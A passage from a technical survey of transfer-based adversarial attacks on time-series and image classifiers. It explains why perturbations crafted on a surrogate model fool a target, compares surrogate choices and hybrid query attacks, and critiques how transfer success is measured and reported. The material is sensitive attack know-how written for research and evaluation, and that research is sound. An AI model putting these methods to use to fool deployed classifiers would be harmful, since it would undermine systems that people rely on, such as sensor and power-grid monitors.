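where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. If it is 0.2, the attacker needs a change about five times as large to do the same damage. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best step is the FGSM one, so the attack depends on how often the signs of the slopes agree, especially where the target's slopes are steep.

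In a linear example with four time points, a positive score means "walking". The target gives a series a score of 0.25, and ε = 0.2.

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate weight | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Target weight | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| White-box step | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Transferred step | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The white-box step lowers the target's score by 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.34, to −0.09, and the label changes. The transferred step is the same except at point 2, where the two models have opposite signs, so there it raises the target's score. In total it lowers the score by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.18, to 0.07, and the label stays "walking". With ε = 0.3, the transferred step lowers the score by 0.27, which is enough to change the label.

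One wrong sign out of four reduces the attack's effect from 0.34 to 0.18, leaving 53 per cent of it. Under an ℓ2 budget, the remaining share would be the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 0.62.

The example also shows that a minimal-change attack can fail on the target. Suppose the surrogate also gives the series a score of 0.25. The absolute values of its weights add up to 1.8, so the attack reaches the surrogate's boundary with a step of 0.25/1.8 = 0.139 and stops there. The same step lowers the target's score by only 0.125, half of what the attacker needs. To fool the target, the attacker has to double the step to 0.278, which lowers the surrogate's score to −0.25. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues maximise the surrogate's confidence in the wrong label instead of minimising the change.

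This derivation relies on a straight-line approximation, which gets worse as the change gets larger. It also doesn't work for a target without usable slopes, such as the nearest-neighbour classifier. Karim and colleagues fooled that classifier thousands of times, even though the formula predicts that no transferred change will ever matter there. In that case, the positions of the two models' boundaries have to line up. Demontis and colleagues also test random forests, which have the same problem.

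### Simple surrogates and fragile targets

Two other quantities matter in the account by Demontis and colleagues. The first is the size of the target's gradient, ‖∇J‖, which appears in the formula above whatever surrogate the attacker uses. A target with a larger gradient is easier to fool, and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, makes the gradient smaller. But gradient sizes can only be compared between models of the same kind, because doubling all the weights of a linear classifier and its constant doubles its gradient without changing any of the labels it assigns.

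The second is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker trained it again on fresh data from the same source. A complex model can have a bumpy loss, with peaks that come only from its particular training set. An attack that climbs such a peak finds an input that fools the surrogate but may not fool even a copy of it trained on other data. Simpler surrogates have fewer of these accidental peaks. Demontis and colleagues tested this on digits, Android malware and faces, using a simpler and a more complex version of each type of model, and report that the simpler ones typically make better surrogates. So the most accurate classifier isn't necessarily the best surrogate, and neither is the one closest to the target in complexity.

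### Fragile features that models share

Aligned gradients explain how an example transfers, but not why two separately trained models should have aligned gradients to begin with. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the alignment to the data. (Ilyas also led the 2018 experiments on query attacks.) They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

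E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

so that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose heartbeats of one class have a tall peak and a faint hum of 0.05 standard deviations left by the recording machine. A classifier can use either feature to tell the classes apart. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can erase or add the hum but can barely change the peak. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use both features. Any other classifier trained on similar recordings will too, so the same change to the hum will fool them all.

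The main evidence is an experiment on images by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every label in the resulting dataset would look wrong. They then trained new networks on this dataset and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 63.3 per cent when they had picked the wrong classes at random and 43.7 per cent when they had used a fixed rule, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the small changes must have contained real information about the classes.

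To connect this with transfer, they made such a dataset with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the dataset were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared fragile features, but five architectures are a small sample.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. This fits the theory, but it also means that some examples exploit quirks of a single model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that robust and fragile features are less distinct than they seem. It argues that perturbations which look meaningless are related to features people recognise, and uses this relationship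 to make targeted examples that transfer well.

The theory is plausible for time series but much less tested. Li and colleagues found that InceptionTime relies mainly on rapid, local detail, which would fit the theory because a small ℓ∞ change can easily alter such detail.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

If an attack partly exploits properties that only the surrogate has, attacks made on a less specialised surrogate should transfer better. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, tested this by stopping the surrogates' training early. They trained five image networks on CIFAR-10 for 90 passes through the data and saved a copy after each pass. They then used the copies as surrogates to attack separately trained networks, with ε = 0.05.

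The iterative attack left a GoogLeNet target with 35.4 per cent accuracy when the surrogate was a fully trained ResNet18, but only 5.6 per cent when it was an undertrained copy of the same model. The best copies for attacking another ResNet18 came from between training passes 20 and 40, even though they were worse classifiers than the final version. For most attacks, the same copy worked best against every target, so an attacker can find a good stopping point without querying the target. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, and a MobileNetV2 surrogate hardly benefited.

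Their measurements also show that aligned gradients only partly explain transfer. The cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients rose sharply after pass 30, when transfer improved, but in many cases it stayed high while transfer got worse again. The curvature of the surrogate's loss, however, was lower at the best stopping point than at the end of training. When curvature is high, the gradient at the original input is a poor guide to what happens several steps later, and the attack is more likely to end on a peak that only the surrogate has. Consistent with this, adding momentum, which carries the attack over small peaks, helped most where curvature was high.

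These explanations are mostly compatible, though they are often presented as rivals. Shared fragile features would make the models' gradients align, and a complex or overtrained surrogate would add gradient components that other models don't share. Alignment at the starting point then matters most for a single-step attack, and curvature matters more as the attack moves further from that point. Miller and Vosoughi's regression, which uses both, accounts for 68 per cent of the variation in the targets' accuracy, although part of that comes from a separate constant for each surrogate architecture.

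### Does a robust surrogate help?

Adversarial training is a defence in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. This should make the model rely less on fragile features, so a model trained this way might be a poor surrogate, at least against ordinary targets.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the opposite. They used four image architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a defended and an undefended version. Attacks built on the defended surrogates worked better against both kinds of target. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models and report that the surrogate's robustness makes no clear difference.

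Awad and colleagues compare defended surrogates with undefended ones, whereas the study that found no correlation compares ten defended surrogates, some better defended than others, attacking other defended models. Across the nine attacks in that study, the correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten surrogates, it would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

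When Fenaux and colleagues compare defended with undefended surrogates, they agree with Awad and colleagues about defended targets but disagree about undefended ones. The table gives the targets' average percentage accuracy on ImageNet after the attack, so a lower figure means better transfer. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are averages over all nine attacks, and their defended surrogate has median robustness.

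| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | Defended | 13.2 | 67.4 |
| Undefended | Defended | 48.1 | 70.0 |
| Defended | Undefended | 26.6 | 67.6 |
| Undefended | Undefended | 32.9 | 42.6 |

The most likely cause is the budget. Awad and colleagues allow changes of 16/255 of the pixel range, four times the 4/255 that Fenaux and colleagues allow on ImageNet. Awad and colleagues say that an attack on a defended surrogate targets features a person would recognise, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and that these take a larger change to disturb. Such an attack could be weak at 4/255 but strong at 16/255. The large budget also makes attacks on defended targets look more effective, because the developers trained those targets to withstand changes of only 2/255. A white-box attack at 5/255 already reduces a defended DenseNet121 to 8 per cent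 accuracy.

The studies also differ in their surrogates and attacks. Awad and colleagues make the cleaner comparison because they use the same four architectures with and without the defence, but they test only one attack. Fenaux and colleagues test many attacks, but their defended and undefended surrogates are different networks from different sources. Testing the same surrogates at both budgets would settle the matter, but neither study does this.

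Even in the results of Awad and colleagues, an undefended surrogate sometimes works better than a defended one. Attacks built on an undefended EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4 per cent, while attacks built on the defended version cut it only to 22.9 per cent. The undefended DenseNet and transformer surrogates also did better than their defended versions against undefended targets from their own families. An attacker who knows the target's family might therefore prefer an undefended surrogate from that family to a defended one from another.

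### What it is worth to know that a target is defended

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an attacker does best with a surrogate that is defended if the target is, and undefended if it isn't, so a developer might want to keep the defence secret. The researchers estimate how much this secrecy is worth by treating the attack as a game. The target's error rates on ImageNet under one attack, VNI-FGSM, are as follows.

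| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the developer has to announce the choice of model, the best option is a defended one. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41 per cent. If the choice is secret, the developer can do slightly better by choosing at random, using an undefended model about 22 per cent of the time. The attacker can then no longer be sure that the surrogate matches the developer's model, and the expected error rate falls by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07 per cent.

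Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for nine attacks on two datasets. Knowing whether the target was defended helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. They present this as evidence that transparency can harm security, and it is, but the harm is tiny because the developer in the game chooses well and the attacker knows it, so the attacker can guess "defended" and usually be right. If the developer had never thought about adversarial examples, that guess would weaken the attack much more. In the table above, a defended surrogate loses 23 points on an undefended target. An attacker facing an unfamiliar time-series classifier may well be up against such a developer.

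### Combining a surrogate with queries

An attacker who has both a surrogate and some access to the target can combine them. At each step, the hybrid attack that Cheng and colleagues tested on power-grid classifiers estimates a direction from queries to the target and adds a direction computed on the surrogate. The two directions have equal weight at first, but the surrogate's weight falls quickly over the next few steps. The surrogate therefore supplies a rough direction early on without using any queries, and the attack relies mainly on the target's outputs by the time the surrogate's errors would start to matter.

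The surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on the same labelled grid events as the targets. Cheng and colleagues assume the attacker obtained this data through a leak or by intercepting it. They also allow the attacker 1,000 queries per recording, whereas most papers grant either data or queries, but not both. They compared the hybrid attack with BitSchedule, the query method it uses internally, which isolates what the surrogate adds.

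| Target | Success, queries only (%) | Success, hybrid (%) | Average queries, queries only | Average queries, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.65 | 63.35 | 715 | 404 |
| MobileNetV2 | 57.55 | 64.59 | 615 | 486 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.57 | 36.23 | 790 | 677 |
| VGG13 | 42.65 | 47.01 | 732 | 669 |

The surrogate adds about 21 percentage points on ResNet-50, which is in the same family, and between 4 and 8 on the other networks. It also reduces the number of queries per recording by over 300 on ResNet-50 but by only 63 on VGG13. The paper reports similar results with other surrogates but gives figures only for this one, so the evidence that family matters comes from a single pair of related networks. The pattern does match the gradient explanation, since a related network's gradients are more likely to have the right signs. The surrogate did no harm here even on unrelated networks,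 probably because its influence fades before it can mislead the search for long.

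## How transferability is measured

The success rates quoted so far use different denominators. Some researchers divide by every series they tested, others exclude series that the target mislabelled before the attack, and others include only those on which the attack succeeded against the surrogate. The same attack can therefore have a success rate of 27 or 47 per cent, depending on which denominator is used.

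### One attack, seven results

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 100 series. Before the attack, the surrogate labels 90 of them correctly and the target labels 80 correctly. Both are right on 75, so both are wrong on 5. The attack fools the surrogate on 72 of the 75 and the target on 27 of those 72, and it changes no other predictions.

In the table, C(x) is the target's label for a series x, S(x) is the surrogate's label for it, y is the correct label, x′ is the altered series and N is the number of series. The sign # means "the number of series for which".

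| Measure | Formula | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw misclassification rate | #[C(x′) ≠ y] / N | 47/100 = 47% | How often is the target wrong on altered series? |
| Fooling rate | #[C(x′) ≠ C(x)] / N | 27/100 = 27% | How often does the change alter the target's answer? |
| Drop in accuracy | accuracy before − accuracy after | 80 − 53 = 27 points | How much accuracy does the target lose? |
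| Relative drop | drop / accuracy before | 27/80 = 33.75% | What share of its accuracy does the target lose? |
| Success where the target was right | #[C(x) = y, C(x′) ≠ y] / #[C(x) = y] | 27/80 = 33.75% | How often does the attack spoil a correct answer? |
| Success where both were right | #[C(x) = S(x) = y, C(x′) ≠ y] / #[C(x) = S(x) = y] | 27/75 = 36% | How often does it do so on series that both models can classify? |
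| Success where the attack fooled the surrogate | the same, counting only series with S(x′) ≠ y | 27/72 = 37.5% | When the attack works on the surrogate, how often does it also work on the target? |

The raw rate is the easiest to calculate, because it needs no predictions for the unchanged series. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses it for images. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) defines the same quantity for motion sensors and calls it the "success score". The raw rate suits an operator who wants to know how often the system will be wrong during an attack, but it is a poor measure of the attack, because the target was already making 20 of those 47 errors.

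Baronov and colleagues report the fooling rate for GENADA. It equals the drop in accuracy here only because every changed prediction went from right to wrong. If the attack had also corrected six of the target's original mistakes, the fooling rate would be 33 per cent and the drop only 21 points. Karim and colleagues considered counting changed predictions but rejected it as "overly optimistic", because the count would include predictions that were only guesses to begin with. Baronov and colleagues also report one minus the F1 score, which can't be calculated from the counts above because it depends on how common each class is and which one counts as positive.

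When a paper reports a drop in accuracy with a per cent sign, as Ismail Fawaz and colleagues do, the figure could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. A drop of 40 per cent from an accuracy of 80 per cent leaves 40 per cent in the first case and 48 per cent in the second.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) calculates the success rate only over inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack, so errors the target already made are not counted. In the example, this rate equals the relative drop in accuracy, but the two differ when an attack also corrects some of the target's mistakes. With the six corrections, the relative drop would be 21/80, or 26.25 per cent, and the success rate would still be 33.75 per cent.

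The rate in the last row of the table suits an attacker who tests each altered series on the surrogate and sends only the ones that work. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call this rate the most popular measure of transfer. They also call it the "fooling rate", although their glossary defines that term as the share of images the target misclassifies. Their formula for untargeted transfer doesn't require either model to have classified the original series correctly. Taken literally, it adds the 10 series the surrogate already misclassified to the denominator and the 5 that both models already misclassified to the numerator, which gives 32/82, or 39 per cent.

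This kind of transfer rate can rise even as the target becomes safer. Suppose the developers of both models make them more robust, so that the attack fools the surrogate on only 20 of the 75 series and the target on 12 of those 20. The transfer rate rises from 37.5 to 60 per cent, but the target's accuracy falls by 12 points instead of 27. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, in groups of image networks, limiting how sharply each network's output can change with its input made the networks individually more robust but raised the transfer rate between them.

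### Comparing transfer with full access

A low success rate may mean that the attack transfers badly or that the target is hard to fool at all. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) therefore adds a normalised rate for comparing targets that differ in white-box robustness. One simple way to normalise is to divide the transferred attack's success rate by that of a white-box attack, which has full access to the target, with the same budget. If the white-box attack makes the target misclassify 60 of the 80 examples it had classified correctly, and the transferred attack makes it misclassify 27, the normalised rate is 45 per cent.

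Gu, Jia and colleagues describe a similar ratio based on the model's output instead of its label. It divides how far the surrogate's perturbation moves the target's output by how far the target's own perturbation would move it. In the linear example with four time points, this ratio was 53 per cent.

These ratios are reliable only if the white-box attack in the denominator is strong. If it is as weak as PGD was in the BlackTreeS experiments, almost any attack would appear to transfer well.

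### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack succeeds only if the target model returns the chosen label k, so the raw rate becomes #[C(x′) = k] / N. The researcher should leave out series that belong to class k and series that the target already assigns to it. Otherwise, with six equally common activities, an attack that does nothing would score about 17 per cent. Sah and Ghasemzadeh aimed their attacks at the label "sitting", and their formula divides by all samples. But some of their scores are exactly zero, so they must have left out the series that were already "sitting".

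*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) uses a more lenient measure for images, the top-5 matching rate, which counts an attack as successful if the chosen label is among the target model's five highest-scoring classes. This is reasonable with 1,000 classes but not with the eight in UWave, where a random ranking would succeed 62.5 per cent of the time. The survey by Gu, Jia and colleagues suggests reporting how far the correct label falls in the ranking under an untargeted attack, or how close the chosen label comes to the top under a targeted one. With only two classes, the predicted label already determines the rank.

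### The surrogate-by-target matrix

Adversarial examples can transfer much better from one network to another than in the opposite direction. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, examples made on the image network VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 did not transfer very well to VGG. A single figure for transfer between two architectures hides this difference, so researchers should report a matrix with one row for each surrogate and one column for each target. The figures below are invented.

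| Surrogate | ResNet as target | FCN as target | LSTM as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| FCN | 50 | 85 | 15 |
| LSTM | 30 | 25 | 70 |

Averaging along a row shows how good a surrogate is, and averaging down a column shows how vulnerable a target is. Both averages should leave out the diagonal, where the surrogate and the target are the same model and the attack is white-box. ResNet's row averages 40 without the diagonal and 57 with it.

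Including the surrogate in the average can hide differences in how well attacks transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues average over 13 models, including the surrogate, and FGSM leads its iterative version by only 2.6 points (30.3 against 27.7). Without the surrogate, the lead is 7 points. The lead is smaller in their average because the iterative attack is much better than FGSM at fooling the surrogate, which supplied the gradients.

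The diagonal would be more useful with a second figure for transfer to a network with the same architecture but different random starting weights. This same-recipe figure gives a more realistic upper limit for transfer than the white-box figure.

The choice of models also limits what a transfer matrix can show. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers 3,500 configurations of medical-image attacks but tests each surrogate only on targets from its own architecture family, so it doesn't measure transfer between families. Forecasting models don't predict labels, so *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports the percentage rise in prediction error, averaged over the three models other than the surrogate.

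### What spoils a comparison

The most common problem is clean error, the mistakes a model already makes on unmodified inputs. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, iterative FGSM scores 36.5 per cent on VGG-16 and a stronger variant with momentum scores 84.7, but on an adversarially trained model they score 39.7 and 43.6. Most of the roughly 40 per cent on the adversarially trained model is probably clean error. All but one of the targeted attacks score 0.3 per cent or less on that model, as we would expect if it made most of its mistakes even without an attack, because those mistakes would rarely match the chosen label.

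Sah and Ghasemzadeh's results show the opposite discrepancy. On one of their datasets, the Carlini-Wagner attack has a success score of 7.11 per cent against a nearest-neighbour classifier that already mislabels 20.9 per cent of unchanged test inputs. If they had really divided all misclassified inputs by all inputs, the score should have stayed near 20 per cent or above, because the attack changes the inputs so little. They may have attacked only inputs that the surrogate classified correctly, which would also remove many of the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes. Readers can't tell whether they did, and this affects every comparison with another study.

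A high success rate also means little without a control that adds random noise of the same size. Sah and Ghasemzadeh cite earlier work for the claim that random noise fools models far less often than adversarial changes do, but their heatmaps compare five attacks and don't include random noise. A control would be especially useful here because their main perturbation budget was 0.5 on features scaled from −1 to 1, which is a quarter of the full range.

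A random-noise control matters most for short series. If a linear classifier gives each of T points a weight of size m, FGSM shifts the score by ε·m·T, while random signs typically shift it by ε·m·√T. The ratio, √T, is about 22 for 500 points and 4.9 for 24. On a series of 24 points, a transferred attack that keeps a fifth of its white-box effect therefore moves the score about as far as random noise typically does, although the noise moves it in the wrong direction half the time. For FGSM, a fair control moves every point up or down at random by exactly ε. For other attacks, the researcher can shuffle the signs or the time points of the attack's perturbation, which keeps its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms the same.

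Budgets on different scales cause a similar problem, and attacks that minimise the change have no fixed budget. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner by choosing strong settings for each, clipping the changes to an ℓ∞ limit and measuring how similar the altered images looked to the originals. A curve of transfer against budget would be better than any single value. Reporting the actual size of the changes as well would add little work, because the size depends on the surrogate and the attack but not on the target. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* calculates it once for each surrogate, attack and budget.

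The surrogate and the target may also share training data. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that image attacks often rely on knowledge of the target's training dataset and number of classes, which inflates transfer scores. Time-series researchers can easily make the same mistake if they follow the UCR archive's standard split, because they then train both models on the same series.

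Relying on a single random seed is another weakness, because it tests only one pair of trained surrogate and target, and retraining either could change the result. Training five of each would give 25 pairs and some idea of the spread, although the pairs would not be independent because each model appears in five of them. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) averages clean accuracy and F1 over five measurements because its defence is random, and transfer studies should train their surrogates and targets at least that many times.

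### Small test sets and uncertain rates

Even with the models fixed, a rate from a small test set is uncertain. If an attack fools a share p of n series, the Wilson method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The UWave test set in the BlackTreeS experiments had 88 series. The table gives intervals for three results on the recurrent network BiRNN and for a rate of 50 per cent, where the interval is widest.

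| Result | Series fooled | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model | 2 of 88 | 2.3% | 0.6 to 7.9% |
| AutoZOOM | 16 of 88 | 18.2% | 11.5 to 27.5% |
| BlackTreeS | 23 of 88 | 26.1% | 18.1 to 36.2% |
| A rate of one half | 44 of 88 | 50.0% | 39.8 to 60.2% |

The intervals for AutoZOOM and BlackTreeS overlap a good deal, but this doesn't prove that the attacks are equally good. Both attacks used the same series, so a sharper comparison would look only at the series where one attack fooled the classifier and the other didn't. That would require published results for each series.

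For conditional rates, n is the rate's denominator, not the size of the test set. In the worked example, 27 out of 72 has an interval of 27 to 49 per cent, so the difference between 36 and 37.5 per cent is negligible. The difference between 27 and 47 per cent is not due to sampling, because both figures divide the same 27 successes by different denominators.

### Averages over an archive

An average transfer rate of 40 per cent could mean 40 per cent on every dataset, or 80 per cent on half of them and zero on the rest. Even the white-box results of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues vary widely between datasets. BIM lowered ResNet's accuracy by 70.2 points on FordA but was much less effective on short series such as those in ItalyPowerDemand.

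The reported success rate also depends on how results are averaged across datasets. Suppose an attack fools 18 of 30 series in one dataset and 300 of 3,000 in another. The mean of the two rates is 35 per cent, but the rate over all 3,030 series is 10.5 per cent. Total counts like those of Karim and colleagues therefore mostly reflect the datasets with large test sets.

### The Wilcoxon test

Time-series researchers usually compare two attacks over many datasets with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the two attacks' results on each dataset and ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs. It then adds up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones. If neither attack were better, each rank would be equally likely to come from a positive or a negative difference, so the two sums should be similar.

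Suppose attack A beats attack B by 12, 9, 5 and 1 points on four datasets and loses by 2 points on a fifth. The loss is the second smallest difference, so the negative ranks sum to 2 and the positive ones to 13. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the signs, and three of them give a negative sum of 2 or less. Doubling this to allow for differences in either direction gives p = 6/32, or 0.19, which is not significant.

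If A had won on all five datasets, p would still be 2/32, or 0.06. A study with five datasets can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with this test, however large the differences. With three datasets, as in GENADA, the lowest possible value is 0.25.

With many datasets, by contrast, a tiny but consistent difference can produce a very small p-value. If A beat B by a tenth of a point on each of 85 datasets, p would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁶, although the difference would hardly matter. The p-value measures how consistent a difference is, so readers also need the median difference to judge its size.

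Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report p ≤ 10⁻¹⁵ for BIM against FGSM on ResNet and p ≤ 10⁻⁷ when they tried the same altered series on the FCN. The second value shows that BIM's changes lowered the FCN's accuracy more consistently than FGSM's did, though it can be misread as evidence that transfer is significant. To test transfer itself, one would run the test on the differences between each dataset's result and the result for random noise of the same size.

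Karim and colleagues report p = 0.0007 for label-only attacks on their two targets, but a p-value doesn't show which target resists the attacks better. They also ran the test on counts instead of rates, so datasets with large test sets tend to get the highest ranks.

The calculation treats datasets as independent, which is doubtful for an archive that contains several sets of finger-bone outlines and two sets of engine noise from the same competition. If the researcher trained each model only once, the p-value also does not measure how much the results would vary with retraining.

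### Rules from the image benchmarks

Image researchers have tried to settle many of these questions with a common test. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, which runs more than 30 attack methods. It uses 5,000 images that every target classifies correctly, which removes clean error. In the worked example, the same rule would leave only the 75 series that both models got right, and the raw rate, the relative drop and the success rate would all be 36 per cent.

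The benchmark reports the targets' accuracy on altered images instead of a success rate, because new targets are then easier to add. For each attack and surrogate, it averages the accuracy over the other models. It then reports the average, best and worst of these figures across surrogates, so readers can see when an attack works well from only one surrogate.

TA-Bench also has rules about fair competition:

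- The attacker doesn't know the target's preprocessing, and the test includes it.
- Researchers choose an attack's settings on 500 separate images, then also test it on 15 further models that played no part in that choice.
- If a method computes many gradients per step, its baseline gets the same number.
- A new method has to improve on a strong basic attack, not just on iterative FGSM.

The last two rules changed some conclusions. Three published methods that average gradients over many altered copies of an image did worse than simple baselines given the same amount of computation. The FIA method was clearly better than plain iterative FGSM, but adding it to the stronger basic attack made that attack worse. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses iterative FGSM as the common baseline for its ten methods and treats beating it as a sign of a better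 attack. The TA-Bench results suggest that this test is too easy.

In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only with others of the same type, reporting how much computation each attack uses, and testing on convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. They also recommend saving altered images as PNG or JPG files before testing them, because several studies test floating-point images that ordinary image files could not store exactly.

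The two benchmarks' figures still aren't comparable, because TA-Bench allows changes of up to 8/255 and Wang, Ge and colleagues allow up to 16/255, and only TA-Bench excludes inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack.

Some of these rules are hard to apply to time series. Testing only on series that every model classifies correctly can leave very few in a small dataset. If ten classifiers were each 80 per cent accurate and made independent mistakes, all ten would be right on only 11 per cent of the series, or about nine of the 88 in UWave. Real classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same series, so more would remain, but these would be the easiest to classify and probably the hardest to attack. For small datasets, it makes more sense to select the series separately for each pair of models and report how many were selected.

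### What saving does to an altered series

The sensor or its software limits what a time series can record, much as a file format limits what an image can store. Suppose a power meter stores readings in steps of 10 watts. Every original reading is a multiple of 10, so rounding removes any change of less than 5 watts. In the household example, ε = 0.1 allows changes of up to 2 watts on the quiet night, so the stored series would be identical to the original. On the evening of cooking it allows changes of up to 90 watts, and changes that large would survive rounding.

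Rounding can also enlarge a change. On the quiet night, ε = 0.3 allows a change of 6 watts, which the meter would store as 10. Each point then changes by half a standard deviation, which is over the budget. Researchers should therefore measure the change again after rounding. The problem is much smaller for images, because a budget of 8/255 is eight whole steps of an ordinary image file.

Re-normalisation has a different effect. If the original series x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system normalises the altered series again, a small change δ becomes approximately

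δ′ ≈ δ − mean(δ) − x · mean(x·δ),

where mean(x·δ) is the average over all time points of the measurement times its change. The first subtraction removes any shift that is the same at every point, and the second removes any part of the change that merely stretches or shrinks the series.

In the five-point toy example, the FGSM step lowers the score by 4ε without re-normalising and by about 3.7ε with it, so the attacker needs an ε of about 0.08 instead of 0.075. Re-normalising removes shifts and stretches of the series, and the attack keeps most of its effect because its jagged pattern resembles neither. A smooth attack that raises most of the series together would lose much more of its effect.

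Other preprocessing can reduce transfer more. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that resizing adversarial images can reduce it greatly. The equivalent for a time series is resampling. If a system halves the sampling rate by averaging neighbouring pairs, changes of +0.1 and −0.1 within a pair cancel out, and FGSM noise often has this sawtooth shape. When Li, Guo and colleagues restored the targets' normal preprocessing, the success rate of one attack fell from 13.8 to 12.2 per cent. The loss could be larger for time series, but nobody seems to have measured it.

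A realistic test would convert the altered series back to physical units, round it to the sensor's resolution, save it, and run it through all of the target's preprocessing. This is difficult with the UCR archive because its curators z-normalised most of the series. Where the original units are lost, researchers could at least try several plausible resolutions and report the one at which the attack stops working.

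### No shared benchmark for time series

There appears to be no shared benchmark for transfer attacks on time-series classifiers. The UCR archive provides common data and fixed splits, but not common surrogates, targets, budgets or measures. The nearest thing to a shared test is the code, trained models and altered test series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues released with their 2019 paper for each of the 85 datasets. Others can try these series on their own classifiers, as in the *TSFool* experiments, but all the series come from one ResNet surrogate with one budget.

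*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes an earlier benchmark, apparently Siddiqui and colleagues' *Benchmarking Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Time-Series Data* (2020), as an extensive comparison of defences. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* uses all 128 UCR datasets and limits changes to 0.1, but its six attacks are white-box. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* compares six large models on eight datasets from a common collection, but those models forecast values instead of assigning labels.

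### What a transfer study should report

Until there is a benchmark, a study of transfer between time-series classifiers should report at least the following:

- The number of test series, how many the surrogate, the target and both classified correctly, and how many the attack then fooled on each. Readers can calculate most of the measures above from these counts.
- For targeted attacks, the chosen label and which series the researchers left out.
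- The full matrix of surrogates and targets for each dataset, with white-box results kept apart from the averages.
- What the attacker knew, including whether the two models shared training data and preprocessing.
- Results at several budgets, with the norm, the scaling of the data and the actual size of the changes.
- The result for random noise of the same size.
- The spread over several trained surrogates and targets, and a confidence interval for each small test set.
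- The median difference and the number of wins and losses next to any p-value.
- The number of gradient computations, for the attack and its baselines.
- Results after rounding, saving and the target's own preprocessing.

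## Experiments on transfer between classifiers trained on the same data

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published the first transfer result on a large collection of time series. They altered the UCR test series using ResNet, then gave them to an FCN trained on the same data. The table shows the average fall in accuracy over the 85 datasets, in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet (white-box) | FCN (transferred) |
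|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.2 | 38.2 |
| BIM | 56.9 | 42.8 |

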